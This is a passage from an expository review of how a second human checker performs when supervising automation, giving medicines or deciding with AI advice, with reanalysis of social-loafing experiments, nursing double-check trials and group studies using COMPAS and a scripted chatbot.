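The researchers counted a cross-check as complete only if one person had opened both readings. This slightly understates how much people protected against errors, since someone who opened only one reading could still have noticed some.

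### Strong partners and weak ones

Domeinski, Wagner, Schöbel and Manzey (2007) ran the first experiment in the series, comparing people who believed they were supervising the automation alone with people who believed a crewmate was supervising it too. According to Cymek and colleagues, those who thought they had a crewmate cross-checked significantly less often and had a higher risk of omission errors. Manzey, Böhme and Schöbel (2013) found the same.

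Neither experiment showed whether two people together do better than one. The researchers did not compare a pair's combined checks with a solo operator's, and the solo operators checked so thoroughly that the comparison would have meant little. If a person working alone checks 97 of 100 outputs, for example, a partner can add at most three.

Domeinski and colleagues also looked at social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a partner they expect to do badly. A later experiment by Marold (2011), described in Bertović's *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (2016), gives clearer evidence of it. Marold told some participants that they shared the supervision with a partner, and told others that they shared it with a partner who was keen to do well. Both groups put in less effort than people working alone. Another group, told that their partner might loaf, put in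 more effort, but Bertović does not specify whether they put in more than the people working alone or only more than the others with partners.

This seems to contradict Kerr's air pump experiment, in which people whose partner relied on them also reduced their effort. Williams and Karau, whose work Bertović summarises, argued that people compensate for a weak partner only when the result matters to them. Pumping air towards a target may not have mattered enough to Kerr's participants, though a simulated chemical plant in a student laboratory is not obviously more important. The results may also differ because Kerr's participants had watched their partner loaf, while Marold's had only heard that theirs might.

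An employer could try to exploit this by warning each operator not to count on the other, but the warning would be hard to sustain. If it worked, both operators would check nearly everything, and each would soon have good evidence that the other was reliable.

### How much a pair covered

In 2016, Cymek and colleagues compared a pair's combined checks with those of one person. They randomly assigned 36 people, 35 of them students, to work alone or with a partner. The experimenters introduced the partners to each other, sat them side by side with a movable wall between them, and told them not to talk. Partners shared the supervision of the automation, but each managed their own orders and coolant. The experimenters told them that only the team's performance would count, and that a check by either partner would count for both.

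Over about 48 minutes the automation produced 144 outputs, or one every 20 seconds on average. The experimenters told participants that it was reliable but not perfect, then ran it without any failures to build trust the way a very reliable system does in a real plant. The experiment therefore measured how often people checked, but could not measure how many failures they would have detected.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112.28 outputs. People with a partner checked 84.56 each, about a quarter fewer, a statistically significant difference (p = .03). Counting any output that at least one of them had fully checked, the two partners together covered 125.00, which was not significantly more than one person working alone (p = .18).

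As with Skitka's pairs, the benchmark is two independent people who each check as often as a solo operator. Solo operators left 22 per cent of outputs unchecked, so two such people would both skip the same output about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). That is 7 outputs in 144, so together they would cover about 137. The table lists this figure with the measured ones and the coverage expected from two independent people who each check as often as the people with partners did.

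| Who checked | Outputs fully checked (of 144) | Outputs left unchecked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.72 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59.44 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 19.00 | 87% |
| Calculated: two independent people checking at the partners' rate | 119 | 25 | 83% |
| Calculated: two independent people checking at the solo rate | 137 | 7 | 95% |

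Between them, partners checked slightly more than the 119 outputs expected if they had checked independently at their individual rates, so there is no sign that they tended to skip the same outputs. They fell short of 137 because each person checked less, as the theory of social loafing predicts.

On average, one person left about 32 outputs unchecked and a pair left 19. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have left 7. These averages suggest that loafing cancelled about half of the gain from a second person, although Cymek and colleagues conclude in their abstract that it can "fully compensate" for that gain.

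The experiment was too small to settle whether pairs cover more outputs than a solo operator. The results are compatible with pairs covering anywhere from 6 fewer outputs to 31 more, a range calculated from the published test statistic. That range includes both no benefit and the full benefit of 25 more outputs that independent partners would have brought. The same method puts the loss from loafing at anywhere from 2 to 53 checks per person, so its size is just as uncertain.

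The true uncertainty about the pairs is probably greater than reported. The test comparing them with solo operators has 34 degrees of freedom, which implies 36 separate scores in two groups. Two partners share one team score, so there should have been fewer scores than people. The researchers seem to have entered each team's score twice, once for each partner, which makes the sample look larger than it was.

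### Changes over the session

The pairs clearly outperformed solo operators for about the first eight minutes. After that their advantage nearly disappeared, except in one later four-minute block. This happened mainly because the solo operators improved, while the individual partners checked slightly less often over time.

The solo operators' improvement is surprising, because a machine that never fails should make people careless. Cymek and colleagues suggest that these people were still learning the job and settling into a routine. If so, 48 minutes was too short for carelessness to outweigh the benefit of practice, and we can't predict from the experiment how either group would behave after a month. Solo operators might eventually become careless too, which would leave more for a second person to catch, but the partners' decline might also continue. Cymek and colleagues recommend longer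 sessions to find out.

Questionnaires after the session showed that participants had understood the arrangement, as those working alone agreed much more strongly that they were solely responsible for supervising the automation. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how motivated or liable they felt, or in how well they thought they had done, even though people with partners checked a quarter less. A supervisor would not have learned of this difference by asking the operators whether they were taking the job seriously.

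### Dividing the work without talking

Two partners made about 169 full checks between them, about 50% more than one person working alone. They covered only 125 different outputs, so about 44 of those checks repeated one that the partner had also made. If the partners had been able to agree to take alternate chambers, they could have covered all 144 outputs with about 25 checks to spare.

Some of what the researchers measured may therefore have been an attempt to share the work fairly. A person who believes that a partner is checking too might reasonably aim to check about half of the outputs, or 72, and these people checked more than that. But they could not see which half the partner was checking. However, a pair that divides the outputs gives up redundancy, because nobody else checks each output for mistakes the first person missed. Whether dividing them is better depends on whether operators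 mostly fail by not looking or by misreading what they see.

The partners in the Berlin experiments couldn't talk to each other, so the experiments measured only the effect of knowing that somebody else is checking. Partners in a real control room can point out a strange reading or ask whether anyone has checked a chamber. They can also reassure each other wrongly or defer to a senior colleague, as the F-15 pilots over Iraq seem to have deferred to each other. We can't tell from these experiments whether talking would have made the pairs better or worse.

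The researchers did not report how participants performed on the orders and the coolant, so it is unclear what people with partners did with the time they saved. If they used it to manage the coolant better, the plant would have gained something in return for the lost checks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek's later review of this research and her own further experiments, suggests that a heavy workload may increase loafing, because people who work with machines hand over more of a shared task when they are busy. But Cymek also notes that people loaf less on difficult tasks, where they can see that a partner might not manage alone, so a heavy workload could instead reduce loafing. No experiment in the series varied the workload to test which effect is stronger.

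### Expecting individual feedback

The 2013 experiment by Manzey, Böhme and Schöbel also tested a remedy. It compared people working alone, people sharing the task with a partner, and people sharing the task who expected the experimenters to log their individual checking and give them feedback on it. Bertović recounts that people who shared the task without expecting feedback checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected automation failure, and that expecting feedback reduced this effect.

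Cymek pursued the idea in two experiments, published as *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). Participants again worked alone or with a partner, and this time the automation did fail. The experimenters told some of those with partners that only the team would be evaluated, and the others that they would get feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Even with both partners' results combined, these teams did not do better than one person.

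The people who expected individual feedback checked about as often as solo operators and found about as many failures. Their teams outperformed people working alone, which is the expected benefit of redundancy when partners keep up their effort.

Two people can still find more failures than one even if each finds 25 per cent fewer than they would alone. If solo operators find 70 per cent of failures, for example, each partner would find 52.5 per cent, and the two working independently would find 77 per cent between them. The benefit disappears once solo operators find about 89 per cent, because each partner would then find about 67 per cent and the pair would also find about 89 per cent.

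If the teams without feedback truly had no advantage, either the solo operators were finding about nine failures in ten, or partners tended to miss the same failures, perhaps because some were harder to notice. The teams may also have had a small advantage that the experiments could not detect. Modest loafing can cancel the value of a partner when people working alone are already very good at catching errors, but if they miss many, a partner who loafs to the same degree still helps.

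These results are compatible with the 1998 study of airline pilots, in which making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Those pilots flew alone, so they had no partner to rely on and no loafing to correct. In Berlin, the expectation of feedback raised people with partners only to the level of solo operators. Both results fit the view that individual evaluation restores the effort people withhold when they share a task, but does not remove the automation bias they already have when they work alone. Solo operators in the 2016 experiment still left 22 per cent of outputs unchecked.

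Like the people in Harkins and Jackson's experiment whose lists could be compared, the feedback group had a specific reason to believe that someone would look at their work. A general statement of responsibility does not provide one. To get the same effect, a plant would have to examine each operator's checks and give the operator feedback on them. The effect may not last, because the participants in Berlin expected feedback only once, after a single session, whereas an operator who receives a report every week and sees that nothing follows from it may start to ignore it.

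### Looking without noticing

Counting clicks is an easy way to produce feedback, but people can open a reading without paying attention to it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The pictures were blurred except inside a small window that the student moved, so the software recorded how much of each board the student uncovered.

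The robot correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects and missed five. Students in both groups uncovered almost all of every board, but those working after the robot found only 3.3 of the five missed defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. They had apparently paid less attention to the boards because they had come to expect that the robot had found everything.

If a similar loss occurs in the control room, click counts understate the effect of having a partner. The loss may be smaller there because the readings are simpler than circuit boards, and an operator only has to see whether a temperature is normal. Even so, an employer who gave feedback on clicks alone might find that operators clicked more without noticing more. Feedback on detected errors would be better, but a reliable machine makes too few errors for employers to give it.

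Airports have a partial answer for baggage screening. Cymek's review describes how X-ray machines insert fake pictures of weapons among the real bags, mainly because people overlook things they seldom see. The same technique would let a supervisor work out how many threats each screener finds. A chemical plant using it would have to make sure the system never acted on an inserted false diagnosis.

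### Students and professional operators

All these experiments on shared supervision used students or other volunteers, and those in the 2016 experiment had no experience of the task and earned 15 euros or course credit. Karau and Williams's theory suggests that professionals would loaf less, because the safety of a real plant matters more to them than that of a simulated plant does to a student. But Cymek's review points out that people may feel less observed at work than in a laboratory, which could make professionals loaf more. She calls for field tests. Until those are done, the figure of a quarter is an estimate for novices in one kind of simulation, from a single research group that used similar software each time.

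People in these experiments mainly made omission errors. The automation went ahead with its planned action unless somebody stopped it, so an operator who did nothing let the mistake through. Many workplaces, including the military headquarters that approve targets, require a person to accept each recommendation before anything happens. That rule ensures that somebody responds to every output, but a person can accept a recommendation without opening the data behind it, as quickly as these operators ignored one.

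## One checker after another in laboratories, hospitals and industry

The control-room partners in Berlin checked at the same time. When people check one after the other, the second may know the first checker's verdict before looking, and the first knows that someone else will check later.

### Seeing the first verdict

Dietlind Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested this arrangement in two simulated quality-control experiments, published as *Sequential Human Redundancy* (2022). They compared people who inspected chemical products alone with pairs who inspected the same products one after the other. In one experiment the check was blinded, and the second checkers showed no sign of loafing.

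In the other experiment, the second checkers could see the first person's decisions. According to Cymek and colleagues, the second checkers learned from experience that the first person made almost no errors, and they checked less and less often. They therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did.

Even so, these pairs caught more defects than one person did. Suppose the first checker finds 90 of 100 defects. An attentive second checker might find 9 of the remaining 10. One who loafs might find only 5, but the pair still finds 95. The pair does better than one checker even when the second loafs, provided that the first works as hard as before and the second doesn't overturn correct decisions. In the parallel experiments both partners cut their effort, so the loss from loafing was larger.

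Blinding probably helps for two reasons. The second checker can't see how good the first one is, so has less reason to relax, and also meets defects more often. If 50 products in 1,000 are defective and the first person has marked 45 of them, a second person who sees the marks has only 5 left to find among 955 products, while a blinded checker has 50 to find among 1,000. But most of the blinded checker's work repeats what the first person did, and somebody then has to settle the disagreements.

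A blinded check also gives a supervisor an estimate of how many defects got past both people. Suppose the first checker finds 45 defects, the second finds 40, and 36 appear on both lists. The second checker found 36 of the first one's 45, or 80 per cent. If 80 per cent is also the second checker's success rate overall, the 40 defects on the second list imply a total of 50. Together they found 49, so about one escaped. The estimate is too low if some defects are hard for anyone to see, and it leaves out errors that come from a false record both people trusted. But it gives a team some standard for judging its own performance, and having such a standard removed loafing in Harkins and Szymanski's experiments. The method fails if the second checker sees the first one's marks, because the two lists are then no longer independent.

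### Inspecting after a robot

Students who inspected circuit boards after a robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than students who worked alone. The robot's marks were on the boards, so the students who followed it could see its results, just as some second checkers could see the first verdict.

Cymek and colleagues arranged the session so that trust in the robot could build up. The students saw 320 pictures in four blocks, and in the first three blocks the robot's marks were all correct. By the time its first miss appeared, the students had searched for about an hour without finding anything to add. They had sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to about 11, but so had the students who worked alone. Afterwards both groups said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. A supervisor could not have worked out from the software's record or the students'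 own accounts which group was missing more.

The researchers cite two other studies in which people looked without taking in what they saw. In Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), people using an automated aid opened the information that would have exposed its error, but they missed the error and could not say afterwards what the information was. In Sarter and colleagues (2007), most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

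The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the reported p-value of .029 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the expected direction. An ordinary two-sided test on the same statistic gives about .07. The researchers also excluded a student who re-marked the robot's marks and found none of its misses, concluding that she had misunderstood the task. They set their exclusion rules in advance, but if she was relying on the robot, leaving her out made the loss look smaller. The experimenters had placed the robot's marks themselves, so it only appeared to inspect the boards.

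Whatever the size of the loss, the robot's marks and the average student's additions together covered about 94 of the 96 defects, or 98 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for students working alone. But each student searched for about 75 minutes to add about three defects, and a student who realised this would have had a good reason to stop trying.

### Independent and primed checks in hospitals

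Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, each nurse separately checks the patient, drug, dose, time and route against the prescription, and neither tells the other what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, such as the drug's name. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes a medication safety officer who suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

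Double checking medication is common, but the research on it is thin. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. Only three of the 13 explained whether and how they had separated independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients.

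Johanna Westbrook, a health researcher in Sydney who co-wrote that review, then led a study on children's wards, summarised in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026). Observers watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

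Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do one. Nurses checked 36 doses (1 per cent) independently. For 3,296 doses (92.5 per cent), the first nurse primed the second, and the other 231 checks were skipped or left unfinished. There were 72 errors per 100 doses that had a complete double check, and 71 per 100 among the others.

These results apply to primed checks and provide almost no evidence about independent ones. They also do not rule out some benefit from primed checks, because so few doses went without one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error could have been from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher with a double check. The reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except in timing.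 If the nurses on a ward shared a habit that broke the instructions, a second nurse would have seen nothing wrong. An independent check would not fix this kind of common-mode failure.

Optional checks were more promising. For another 1,577 doses, the policy let nurses decide whether to have a second check, and they asked for one 416 times. All but seven of these checks also fell short of full independence, yet there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 per 100 without. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower with a check. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, which suggests that nurses wanted help when they were unsure, and a colleague may take a real question more seriously than a routine one. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and the adjustment may not have removed all of the effect of calmer conditions.

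Better-written rules alone would probably not make checks independent, since the Sydney hospital's rules were already detailed. Most hospitals have less detailed rules. Halligan and her colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts, all of which required double checks for at least some medicines. 63 per cent of the policies mentioned that the check must be independent, but only 26 per cent explained how to make it independent or why that matters. Of the 48 medication safety officers they also surveyed, 4 per cent thought staff always followed the policy.

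In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what makes them do more. Nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms or the lack of a free colleague, and when they thought a check unnecessary. Training, reminders and barcode systems raised the number of checks in some hospitals. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse thought independently. A hospital that counts signatures may therefore record more checks without catching more errors.

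Nurses know about some of these weaknesses and still value the practice. In *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nearly half of the nurses surveyed agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a check, and 28 per cent agreed that the check is often a superficial routine, but only 7 per cent thought there were too many checks. Nurses may value the check partly because it reassures them. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured by a colleague's check because it made their responsibility less of a burden. They suggest that this may be good for nurses' wellbeing, though psychologists call the same feeling diffusion of responsibility.

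### Trials with planted errors

Experimenters can find out what independent checks achieve by planting errors and making sure that nurses check properly. An early trial of double checks, by Douglass and colleagues (2018), put emergency and critical care nurses through a simulated case of sepsis. Nurses noticed a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time with a single check and every time with a double check, according to *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, published by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation. Single checks caught a wrong dose only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for double checks.

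Both gains are larger than two people working independently would produce. If one nurse notices a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time, two working separately would notice it 79 per cent of the time. The same calculation for the wrong dose gives 17 per cent. Perhaps one nurse's doubt prompted the other to look again. But the trial had only about 20 pairs in each group, and the difference for doses, seven successes against two, could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

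In March 2026, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues published a larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 simulated two-hour sessions. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The sessions included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to detect an error.

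The table shows the share of errors they detected. The last column shows the calculated share that two people would detect if they worked independently and each did as well as a nurse checking alone.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check | Calculated for two nurses with no loss of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under 5 years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
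| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

Overall, adding a second nurse achieved about half the gain expected from two independent people. The experienced nurses came close to the full gain. Among the less experienced, double checks did no better than single ones, and the small drop from 73 to 67 per cent could easily be due to chance.

The problem seems to have started with the first checker. Less experienced nurses detected 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were first of two. Since they detected 73 per cent alone, this implies that they detected only about 58 per cent as first checkers. The second nurse must then have caught about a fifth of the remaining errors to bring the pair to 67 per cent. If the first nurse had matched the solo rate, the same second nurse would have brought the pair to about 79 per cent. These figures are rough, because a pair may have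 included nurses of different experience, but they show how a second check can fail to help even when the second person finds errors the first missed.

Independent checking did not prevent this, because it only hides the first nurse's verdict from the second. The first nurse still knows that someone will check afterwards. Sagan's account of overcompensation would predict the same thing.

It is less clear why experienced nurses gained so much more. Alone, they detected fewer errors than their junior colleagues, which left more for a second person to catch. Five years on the wards seems unlikely to make nurses worse at checking, though they may have come to do it more automatically. The plausible ranges for the two groups' solo scores overlap, so some of the difference may be luck. If so, the difference in their gains is also smaller than it looks. The overall result is more certain than the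 split by experience.

In her 2026 article Westbrook writes that nurses in this trial were 10 per cent less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure describes each nurse's own performance. Pairs still did better overall than single nurses, because the second person more than made up for the loss. Westbrook argues in the article for ending mandatory double checks, and she leads a coalition that campaigns for this. She is also an author of most of the recent studies described here, so a replication by a different group would be valuable.

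In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people to work in pairs and spot trains heading down the wrong track. Here too, pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The experiment compared only these two ways of working in pairs, so it does not show whether either was better than one person alone.

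### Dropping the second nurse

Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines in the 2026 trial, and Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly called them unworkable on a busy ward. In the Sydney observations, the second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing a day in that hospital. A hospital could use those hours to watch patients more closely, so a small gain in detected errors isn't enough to show that the checks are worthwhile.

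Westbrook describes a 2024 study in which Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. The study followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. However, deaths and length of stay don't capture most medication errors, because most do no harm, and one unit is too few to rule out a small rise in the rare errors that do.

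The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, still recommends independent checks for selected high-risk medicines despite the weak evidence. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* is a reply to Koyama and colleagues. The institute is right that a lack of good studies does not prove that checks fail, but without such studies hospitals have little reason to believe that checks work. The later 2026 trial supports the institute only in part, since the less experienced nurses gained nothing.

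Both proposals would leave far fewer checks than most hospitals now demand. Westbrook would let nurses decide when they want a second check, and the institute would keep the requirement only for a short list of dangerous medicines. Nurses might do the remaining checks with more care. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year English programme, begun in January 2025, that should provide better evidence. The researchers plan to develop a safe way for one nurse to check alone, and then to test it in a trial in which groups of staff or wards adopt the change at different times.

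### Nine studies outside healthcare

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for studies of two-person checks in other industries. They found nine and rated most of them fair in quality. Two concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and searching pictures. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

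Up to five of these nine pieces of evidence against a second checker are probably the experiments on flight decks and in the Berlin control room, so as few as four may be new. The two aviation studies are most likely Skitka's experiment with students and the companion study of airline crews, since Cymek's later review also refers to two aviation studies that found no advantage for teams. The crew study had no solo pilots, so it could not have shown an advantage.

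The chemical studies are most likely three of the four Berlin experiments: *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, the 2013 experiment by Manzey, Böhme and Schöbel; the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues; and *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. All four experiments used the same simulated plant. If this identification is right, the evidence on chemical manufacturing comes from volunteers in a Berlin laboratory, not from a working plant. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, the summary's claim that two people were never better than one would then fit only the teams that expected no individual feedback.

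That leaves four proofreading and search experiments as independent evidence. The strength of their negative results depends on how likely each experiment was to detect a real benefit. All four would miss it only about 6 per cent of the time if each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, but 41 per cent of the time if each had a 20 per cent chance, which is quite possible for a small experiment looking for a modest benefit. To establish a gain of 11 percentage points, the 2026 trial needed 82 nurses and 640 chances to detect an error.

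## Groups deciding with advice from an AI system

The partners in the Berlin control room couldn't talk to each other, but juries, committees and military staffs have to discuss a case and settle on one answer. Some now do so with a computer's recommendation. Discussion might expose a bad recommendation, or it might spread one person's trust in the machine to the rest of the group.

### Judging defendants with an algorithm in view

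Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, tested this online with 326 people, who predicted whether real defendants from a Florida county would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, current charge and earlier crimes, alongside a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several American states have used. They saw the prediction from the start, so nobody formed an opinion of a case without it.

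In the experiment, 93 people decided alone and 233 worked in 92 groups, whose members had to agree on an answer in a chatroom. The researchers planned groups of three, but 43 groups shrank to two when people dropped out or stopped responding. Everyone began with eight practice cases and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right about only five of the eight, so participants knew it made mistakes. They then judged six more cases without feedback, earning 40 cents for each correct answer.

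Groups gave the same answer as COMPAS in 73 per cent of cases, and individuals in 60 per cent. When COMPAS was wrong, groups followed it 68 per cent of the time and individuals 53 per cent. When it was right, groups followed it 76 per cent of the time and individuals 63 per cent. All three differences were statistically significant. The groups' final answers were right in 57.8 per cent of cases and the individuals' in 55.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

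Overall accuracy hardly changed because COMPAS was right on only about 57 per cent of the pool of cases the researchers drew from. Following it more often raised the groups' accuracy by 13 points on the cases it got right and lowered it by 15 points on the rest, a net gain of about one point. If the program had been right 95 per cent of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have been almost 12 points more accurate than individuals. They would still have accepted 68 per cent of its errors, compared with 53 per cent for individuals. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a group guards against a machine's mistakes.

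Part of the difference may come from the screen layout, because each group's chat opened with an automatic message repeating the COMPAS prediction, which individuals saw only once. Groups did have a smaller racial gap in accuracy, at under 2 points, while individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones.

At the end, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit or blame between themselves, COMPAS and any teammates. When the decision was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much blame they took, after the researchers adjusted each share for the number of parties. Equal adjusted shares mean that a group member accepted only about two-thirds as much blame as someone who decided alone. Some of this reduction comes from splitting the blame among more parties, but it is also consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

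### A starting point and a tiebreaker

The chat logs suggest how the groups came to rely on COMPAS. Many began by saying whether they agreed with its prediction and then argued about whether it was reasonable, instead of starting from the defendant's record. Some members reminded the others of the prediction or cited it to support their own view. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found in its first experiment that people weighed human advice differently from equally valid AI advice, perhaps because they trusted the human advice more. A wrong prediction may therefore be harder to resist once a teammate has endorsed it.

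Some groups also let the algorithm settle disagreements. In one, a member thought a man who had stolen a car might reoffend and another disagreed. A third proposed going with the machine, and the first gave way. In another group, one member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, as a juvenile, and the others dropped the machine's answer at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups overrule an algorithm when a member holds a strong opposing view, and follow it when members' opinions are weak and conflicting. Groups that correctly overruled COMPAS were also more confident in their answer than individuals who did so.

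Using the machine as a tiebreaker undoes the benefit of a second checker. If either member of a pair can block a recommendation, a wrong one gets through only when both accept it, but if the machine's recommendation settles disagreements, a wrong one gets through when either accepts it. The table shows how often groups would follow the algorithm under different rules, assuming each person judges independently and follows it as often as the individuals did.

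| Who decides | Follow it when it is wrong | Follow it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One person (measured) | 53% | 63% |
| Groups of two or three (measured) | 68% | 76% |
| Pair, either member can reject (calculated) | 28% | 40% |
| Pair, a coin toss settles disagreements (calculated) | 53% | 63% |
| Pair, the algorithm settles disagreements (calculated) | 78% | 86% |
| Three people, majority vote (calculated) | 54% | 69% |

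The groups followed wrong predictions more often than they would have by majority vote or coin toss, but less often than if they had let COMPAS settle every disagreement. Occasionally using COMPAS as a tiebreaker could explain the result, and so could the repeated message in the chat. The table also shows that giving each member a veto blocks most of the algorithm's errors, but also most of its correct answers.

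Differences of outlook within a group seemed to reduce its reliance on COMPAS. The researchers had earlier asked each participant to judge eight defendants without COMPAS, to see how race and the seriousness of the charge affected their judgments. They called a group diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in roughly opposite directions. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79. This counts somewhat against the tiebreaker explanation, since groups that use COMPAS to settle disagreements should follow it more often when they disagree more.

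However, the diverse groups were no more accurate. When two defendants differed only in race, the diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as much less likely to reoffend, while the other groups rated the two about equally. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from. A pair can also meet the definition of diversity more easily than a group of three, so the diverse groups may mostly have been pairs.

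### Logic puzzles with a fallible assistant

Natali, Marconi and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot scripted to answer 13 of them correctly. Its first nine answers were correct, to build trust, and the six wrong ones came later.

Every student first spent a minute answering each puzzle alone, before seeing the chatbot's answer. Students working individually then saw its answer and had two minutes to decide. The others worked in teams of four. Some teams saw the chatbot's answer and then discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The other teams discussed it for one minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to reconsider. The table shows the share of correct answers at each stage, with team members' separate answers weighted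 by their confidence.

| Who answered | Members' separate answers | After discussion, before AI advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | – | – | 68.4% |
| Individuals with AI | not given | – | 69.1% |
| Teams that saw the AI's answer first | 57.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Teams that discussed first | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |

The paper describes six teams, but its test statistics and error counts fit seven, of which three saw the AI's answer first and four discussed first. With either number, whether teams saw the answer or discussed first made a difference of less than one puzzle per team. The teams' overall lead over individuals is also uncertain. Even if each of their 133 answers is generously counted as a separate observation, chance alone would produce a lead of this size about 8 per cent of the time.

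In Natali and colleagues' study, teams that talked before seeing the chatbot's advice reduced their errors from 38 to 32 through discussion, then to 19 after seeing the advice and talking for another minute. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that discussion with peers improves performance most. Teams showed less automation bias than individuals, so working in a team seems to have protected people against the chatbot's mistakes. Automation bias was lowest in the teams that talked first, but these teams also kept more of their own wrong answers when the chatbot was right.

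### Proof and the order of advice

The two experiments' results may differ mainly because people can prove the answer to a logic puzzle. A student who spots the rule behind a series of numbers can explain it, and teammates can check the explanation even if the chatbot disagrees. Groups judging Chiang's cases could discuss whether a defendant would stay out of trouble for two years, but they had no way of finding out whose opinion was right. In a pilot study, people who judged these cases without COMPAS were right only 47.5 per cent of the time and often disagreed with one another.

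Natali's students also had their own answers before the chatbot gave its advice, whereas Chiang's participants did not. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites preliminary evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI if they decide for themselves first. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that people who saw an AI's answer and then researched the question online became more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong, possibly because they looked for reasons to agree with it.

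Deciding first also has a drawback, because people cling to their own answers. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. People who disagreed with the AI kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time when it was right. They were somewhat better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but they resisted bad advice mostly because they resisted advice in general.

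In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions and then saw the answers of two AI systems. They changed their answers more readily and were right more often when the systems agreed, and they rejected more good advice when the systems disagreed. Relying on this agreement is sensible if the systems make different mistakes, but it could badly mislead a team if both learned from the same faulty source.

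Neither experiment on groups isolates the effect of seeing the advice before talking rather than after. Chiang's participants always saw the prediction first, and Natali's teams had twice as long to consider the advice if they saw it before talking. A better test would give all teams the same time with the advice and include enough teams to detect a difference of one puzzle.

### A second opinion on the machine's answer

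An organisation can also add a second person without having the two people discuss the decision. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some participants also saw the opinion of another person who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer, as in a blinded check. These participants saw both pieces of advice before deciding.

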